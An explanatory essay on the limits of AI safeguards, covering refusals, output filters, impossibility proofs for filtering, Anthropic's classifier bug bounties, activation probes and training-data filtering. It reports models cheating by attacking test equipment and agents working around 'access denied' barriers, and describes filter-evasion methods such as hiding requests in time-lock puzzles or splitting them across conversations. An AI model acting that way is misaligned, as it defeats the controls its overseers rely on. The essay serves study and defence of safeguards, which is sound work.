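Critics of refusals can cite all of this evidence. If refusals had been the only safeguard on SecureBio's early variant, almost nothing would have stopped the requests in that test. The versions with OpenAI's production safeguards blocked all of them.

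SecureBio concluded that refusals remain an important layer, because someone might get past the classifiers and developers may turn the classifiers off for trusted users. OpenAI likewise combines refusals with classifiers and later detection of abuse.

The main argument for training judgement into a model is that the judgement can apply to situations its developers never listed. OpenAI tested this by giving agents extremely difficult computer-security puzzles and planting an easier prize in the equipment that ran the test. Taking the prize was cheating, but no explicit rule forbade it. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the equipment in 55.4% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI had penalized cheating in other tasks but had not designed training exercises around this kind of trap, so Astra's restraint seems to have carried over to a new situation.

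It did not carry over everywhere. In another test that OpenAI built after training Astra, agents doing office work ran into barriers such as an "access denied" message. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did in 64%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, but the intended behaviour was simple, and a working access control would have enforced it every time.

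How much to rely on a refusal therefore depends on how much harm one failure could do. If a single answer could help someone cause mass deaths, refusing 98% of attempts is not enough, especially when the same person can try again. A wrong answer to the painkiller question does limited harm, and a fixed rule would have to give the nurse, the parent and the poisoner the same reply. A model that usually tells them apart is safer, even though it will sometimes help a poisoner who claims to be a nurse.

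## Filtering free text, and why rules about form cannot catch harmful meaning

Developers would like to make the most dangerous answers impossible to produce, just as interlocks make overvotes impossible. One obstacle is how much a reply can contain.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so a choice among $N$ possibilities carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits. Four questions, each halving the possibilities, are enough to identify one of the 16 valid rankings of three candidates. A 500-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can carry

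$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

| Choice | Possibilities | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's "approve" or "deny" | 2 | 1 |
| A vote for one of five candidates, or none | 6 | 2.6 |
| A ranking of three candidates | 16 | 4 |
| A payment with Ana's bill-paying tool | 90,000 | 16.5 |
| A 500-token reply | 10<sup>2500</sup> | 8,300 |

A payment with Ana's tool carries slightly less information than a single token can. For a reply of 500 tokens, 8,300 bits is a ceiling, because most strings of that length are gibberish. But even if only two tokens made sense at each point, there would be about 3 × 10<sup>150</sup> sensible replies, far too many for anyone to approve or reject in advance.

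An interlock can work even when the number of valid outputs is unlimited. A JSON grammar allows endlessly many records, but a program can enforce it by checking from the text so far whether a bracket may come next. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, call rules about form syntactic and rules about meaning semantic. A ban on a fixed list of slurs is syntactic, while a ban on instructions for illegal activities is semantic.

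Developers can try to approximate a semantic rule with a list of words, but the list will miss misspelled words that readers still understand, and it will also catch innocent text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of technical terms to search training data for dangerous biology. In one part of the data, 9.4% of documents contained at least two of the terms, but a learned classifier judged almost half of those acceptable.

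### Programs that no checker can always judge

Chatbots write code, so a filter may have to decide whether a program is harmful. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no filter can always do this, because of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that behaviour.

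No checker can always determine whether a program will ever delete your files. Suppose one could, and we added a last line that deletes files to a program that otherwise leaves them alone. The new program would delete files exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could also determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

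Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but point out that detecting malicious software is still very hard in practice.

The theorem also allows an overcautious checker that blocks everything it can't verify, although it rules out one that is right about every program. OCaml's compiler works this way and rejects some programs that would have run correctly. A filter could block all code it couldn't prove harmless, but it would then block much of the code people want.

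### Coded text

A second argument from Glukhov and colleagues applies to replies of limited length. They assume that a forbidden text is still forbidden when someone writes it in a code the reader can undo. A filter that checks only the reply can't detect which codes the reader has. Any reply might then be an encoded forbidden text, so a consistent filter has to block everything or nothing.

The argument is valid, but it has little bearing on ordinary filters. A weather forecast could stand for a poison recipe only under a code that turns exactly those words into the recipe, and someone would already need the recipe to devise that code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually lack this knowledge in advance, and that the proof doesn't cover filters that read the user's request along with the reply.

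### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

Glukhov and colleagues' third argument applies even to a filter that judges every reply correctly. A user can ask for several harmless things in separate conversations and combine them into something harmful. Their example is ransomware, a program that keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays. Its parts can be harmless on their own, since backup software also encrypts files. They also mention an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots each do something apparently harmless and together poison a man, although each robot's rules forbid it to harm people.

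A filter that checks each conversation separately can't track what a user has collected across ten conversations, just as the lever machine's interlock couldn't count one person's votes across several visits.

The user has to know which parts to request and how to fit them together. In the extreme case, a model that outputs only single letters could help someone spell out a recipe only if they already had it. The risk is greatest when the parts are hard to make but easy to assemble, or when the model also explains how to assemble them. Glukhov and colleagues think developers should treat this as a computer security problem, because that field has long relied on monitoring users and restricting access where perfect detection is impossible.

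### An argument from cryptography

Most filters use much less computing power than the models they protect, because a filter as large as the model would be slow and expensive. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), companies like filters partly because filters let them fix a vulnerability without fully retraining the model. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues asked whether a filter weaker than its model could still catch every harmful prompt.

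Their proof that it can't uses time-lock puzzles, which the cryptographers Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A sender can quickly lock a message in a time-lock puzzle, but opening it takes a set amount of computing. To open the 1996 version, a computer squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number $n$, and repeats this many times.

With $n = 33$ and a starting number of 2, the first four results are 4, 16, 25 and 31. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't help. But someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can use these factors to work out that the thousandth result is also 31 without doing a thousand squarings. In a real puzzle, $n$ has hundreds of digits and only the sender knows its factors.

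Ball and colleagues proved that a harmful request could be hidden in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that the filter can't distinguish from an ordinary one. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

The proof assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the factors of $n$. Nobody has proved this. *On the Security of Time-Locked Puzzles and Timed Commitments* (Katz, Loss and Xu, 2020) showed that in an idealized model of computation, finding a shortcut would be as hard as factoring $n$. That is reassuring, but assumptions of this kind can fail. *Cryptanalysis of Lattice-Based Sequentiality Assumptions and Proofs of Sequential Work* describes a successful attack on one based on different mathematics.

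The filter also has to be much weaker than the model. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give the model $t$ steps and the filter only $t^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is one half, a model with a trillion steps has a filter with a million. Real filters are often closer to their models in computing power, though a smaller gap might still be enough for an attacker.

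The proof's biggest limitation is that it concerns a model Ball and colleagues designed for the purpose, which looks for a puzzle in its prompt, solves it and obeys the message inside. They admit that this behaviour is contrived. In a revised version of the paper, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), they argue that a filter from an outside body has to work on every model, including ones whose workings that body can't inspect. They also note that cryptographers have dismissed flaws as artificial before. One such flaw let thieves take more than $60 million from users of the Ethereum blockchain in 2016.

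This is a good argument for letting auditors examine a model's internals, which the revised version recommends. It is a weaker reason to doubt a company's filter on a model it trained and can examine. The theorem establishes only that some models defeat every weaker filter, although Quanta Magazine reported that the result should hold for any filter-based system.

Another theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that read the output, and it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies to harm that neither the filter nor the model has time to work out. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. A bomb recipe is different because an expert can recognize it on sight, and the researchers note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize.

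They conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. The theorems support only the narrower claim that nobody can guarantee an outside filter will catch everything. They don't establish how often a good filter would fail, which is what a developer most needs to know.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Some of the best evidence on failure rates comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes filters trained from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to permit and what to restrict. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals.

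A model without refusal training writes sample questions and answers for every category on the list. The researchers then produce many variations by translating the samples, rewording them and disguising them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add harmless text from contractors and train a language model to tell the two apart. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new examples.

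One classifier reads the user's prompt. Another reads the reply as the model writes it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the reply, so a user may see the beginning of a blocked answer.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. The company gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get answers to all ten. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying.

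None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard that required full detail, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports. Some apparent successes exploited the scoring, for example with very long answers that touched on many of the expected points.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software. After the classifier had correctly flagged a reply, the software could still send participants up to 128 more tokens.

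The prototype was also useless as a product because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The researchers built a second version that covered only chemical weapons, with a much longer list of permitted content and different thresholds. They tested it on automated attacks, including types absent from its training data.

| | Model alone | With the second classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 86% | Under 5% |
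| Extra refusals in ordinary use | – | 0.38 percentage points |
| Extra computing | – | 23.7% |

The extra refusals came to about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. They were more noticeable for chemistry questions, so they affected students and chemists more. When the researchers applied the same method to a different constitution that also covered the other weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic.

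A success rate just under 5% would be alarming if an attacker needed only one success. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs reliable answers at many stages. If a project had ten stages and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting full details for each, their chance of getting all ten would be 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. This assumes the stages are independent and the attacker gives up after one failure. An attacker who kept trying would do better, and an expert might need help with only one stage.

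Participants in a bug bounty later found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*. This was presumably in a later round, since the paper reports none.

### Reading the model's own activations

The classifier that read only replies was weak against replies that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the request, as one would expect from Glukhov and colleagues' argument about codes. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the reply together with the request. This made the system more robust but increased the computation it needed by 50%.

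To reduce the computation required, they added a first check that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while producing each token. The check, called a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. It averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. For a mid-sized open model, they calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

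In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends roughly the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

The researchers again paid people to attack each version, this time with eight questions. They called an attack high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

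| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is large and convincing, but the gain in robustness is less certain because people found so few successful attacks on any version. If the final system were no better than the one in the row above it, we would expect about 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, with a nearly even chance of finding at most one. The versions also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests.

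Participants in the program spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found none for the version in the third row either, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools. A failed bounty hunt is therefore some evidence of how much effort an attack takes, but it doesn't show that no attack exists.

The probe partly addresses the problem Ball and colleagues raise. Their theorem on prompts concerns filters without access to the model's internals, whereas the probe reads the model's activations. If the model decodes a hidden request, those activations may reveal the meaning even though the prompt didn't. But the probe relies on what it learned in training, so it can miss unfamiliar meanings.

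Like an interlock, these classifiers act outside the policy, but they block messages based on a learned score and a threshold that someone has to choose. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the hypothetical chatbot with 500 million messages a day would block 250,000 of them, some of them correctly.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. To find these documents, they used the word list described earlier, followed in some versions by the learned classifier. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

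The researchers tested the models on biology questions that were related to weapons but fairly harmless. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge.

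Further training can weaken refusals, which is a particular problem for open models because anyone can download and change their weights. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. They found that these models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as models with other safeguards. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened another safeguard, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but it didn't teach the filtered models anything dangerous.

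The researchers point out that 300 million tokens isn't a large amount. Someone who can run 100 steps of training can probably run thousands, so the main obstacle may be getting good material. The collection of biology texts and tests they drew on cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can still output any string of tokens, including a dangerous recipe, but it would have to guess the details. If a recipe depended on ten details with ten plausible values each, a random guess would be right once in ten billion tries on average. An unfiltered model may have learned the details but refuse to reveal them, in which case a jailbreak could extract them.

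The protection fails when someone supplies the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. An agent with a search tool could find such material by itself, though a person could use the same tool directly. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied summary together.

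Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for tendencies. Other researchers removed abusive text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn a laboratory technique but can pick up rudeness almost anywhere. A model might need examples of abuse to recognize and avoid it.

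All of these models were small and far from the best of their size. A stronger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data, which this experiment couldn't test. Filtering also removes knowledge that legitimate researchers need. The paper suggests a company could keep this knowledge in a separate database and give its model access only when the model is working for trusted users.

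### A fixed menu of approved answers

A developer can make harmful text impossible by choosing every permitted answer in advance, as in the lender's first schema. The model reads the user's question and picks an answer from the list, and ordinary software displays it, so the worst a prompt can do is make the model pick the wrong one. A choice among 1,000 answers carries at most ten bits, compared with the 8,300 bits of a free reply.

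Glukhov and colleagues describe a more flexible version with blanks, which they call prompt templates. An email assistant might summarize a message as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [date] about [topic]". Software can check that the date is a date, but a topic, like the lender's "reason" field, can be any text. Their design keeps the contents of the blanks out of the model so that they can't influence what it does next.

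Approving each answer separately may not be enough, because answers can combine. A menu of 1,000 approved answers allows 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences of ten replies, far too many to check. Even if the menu contained only "yes" and "no", someone free to ask anything could in principle extract a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 8,300 bits would take at least 8,300 correct answers, so limiting the number of questions would help.

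The developer could also restrict users to a fixed list of questions, each with one fixed answer. A table could then replace the model. Nobody could jailbreak the table, but as Glukhov and colleagues admit, it would be far less useful than a language model.

A menu of approved replies can still work well in a narrow service. A poisons helpline might approve an instruction to call emergency services, a standard table of painkiller doses and a message for people who say they want to hurt someone. A parent whose toddler has been playing with a medicine bottle would get what he needs if the model picked the right reply. A nurse whose patient has liver disease and takes two other medicines would probably find nothing that fits, and would have to ask a person. Someone who falsely claimed to be a nurse could still get the dose table, but nothing more dangerous.
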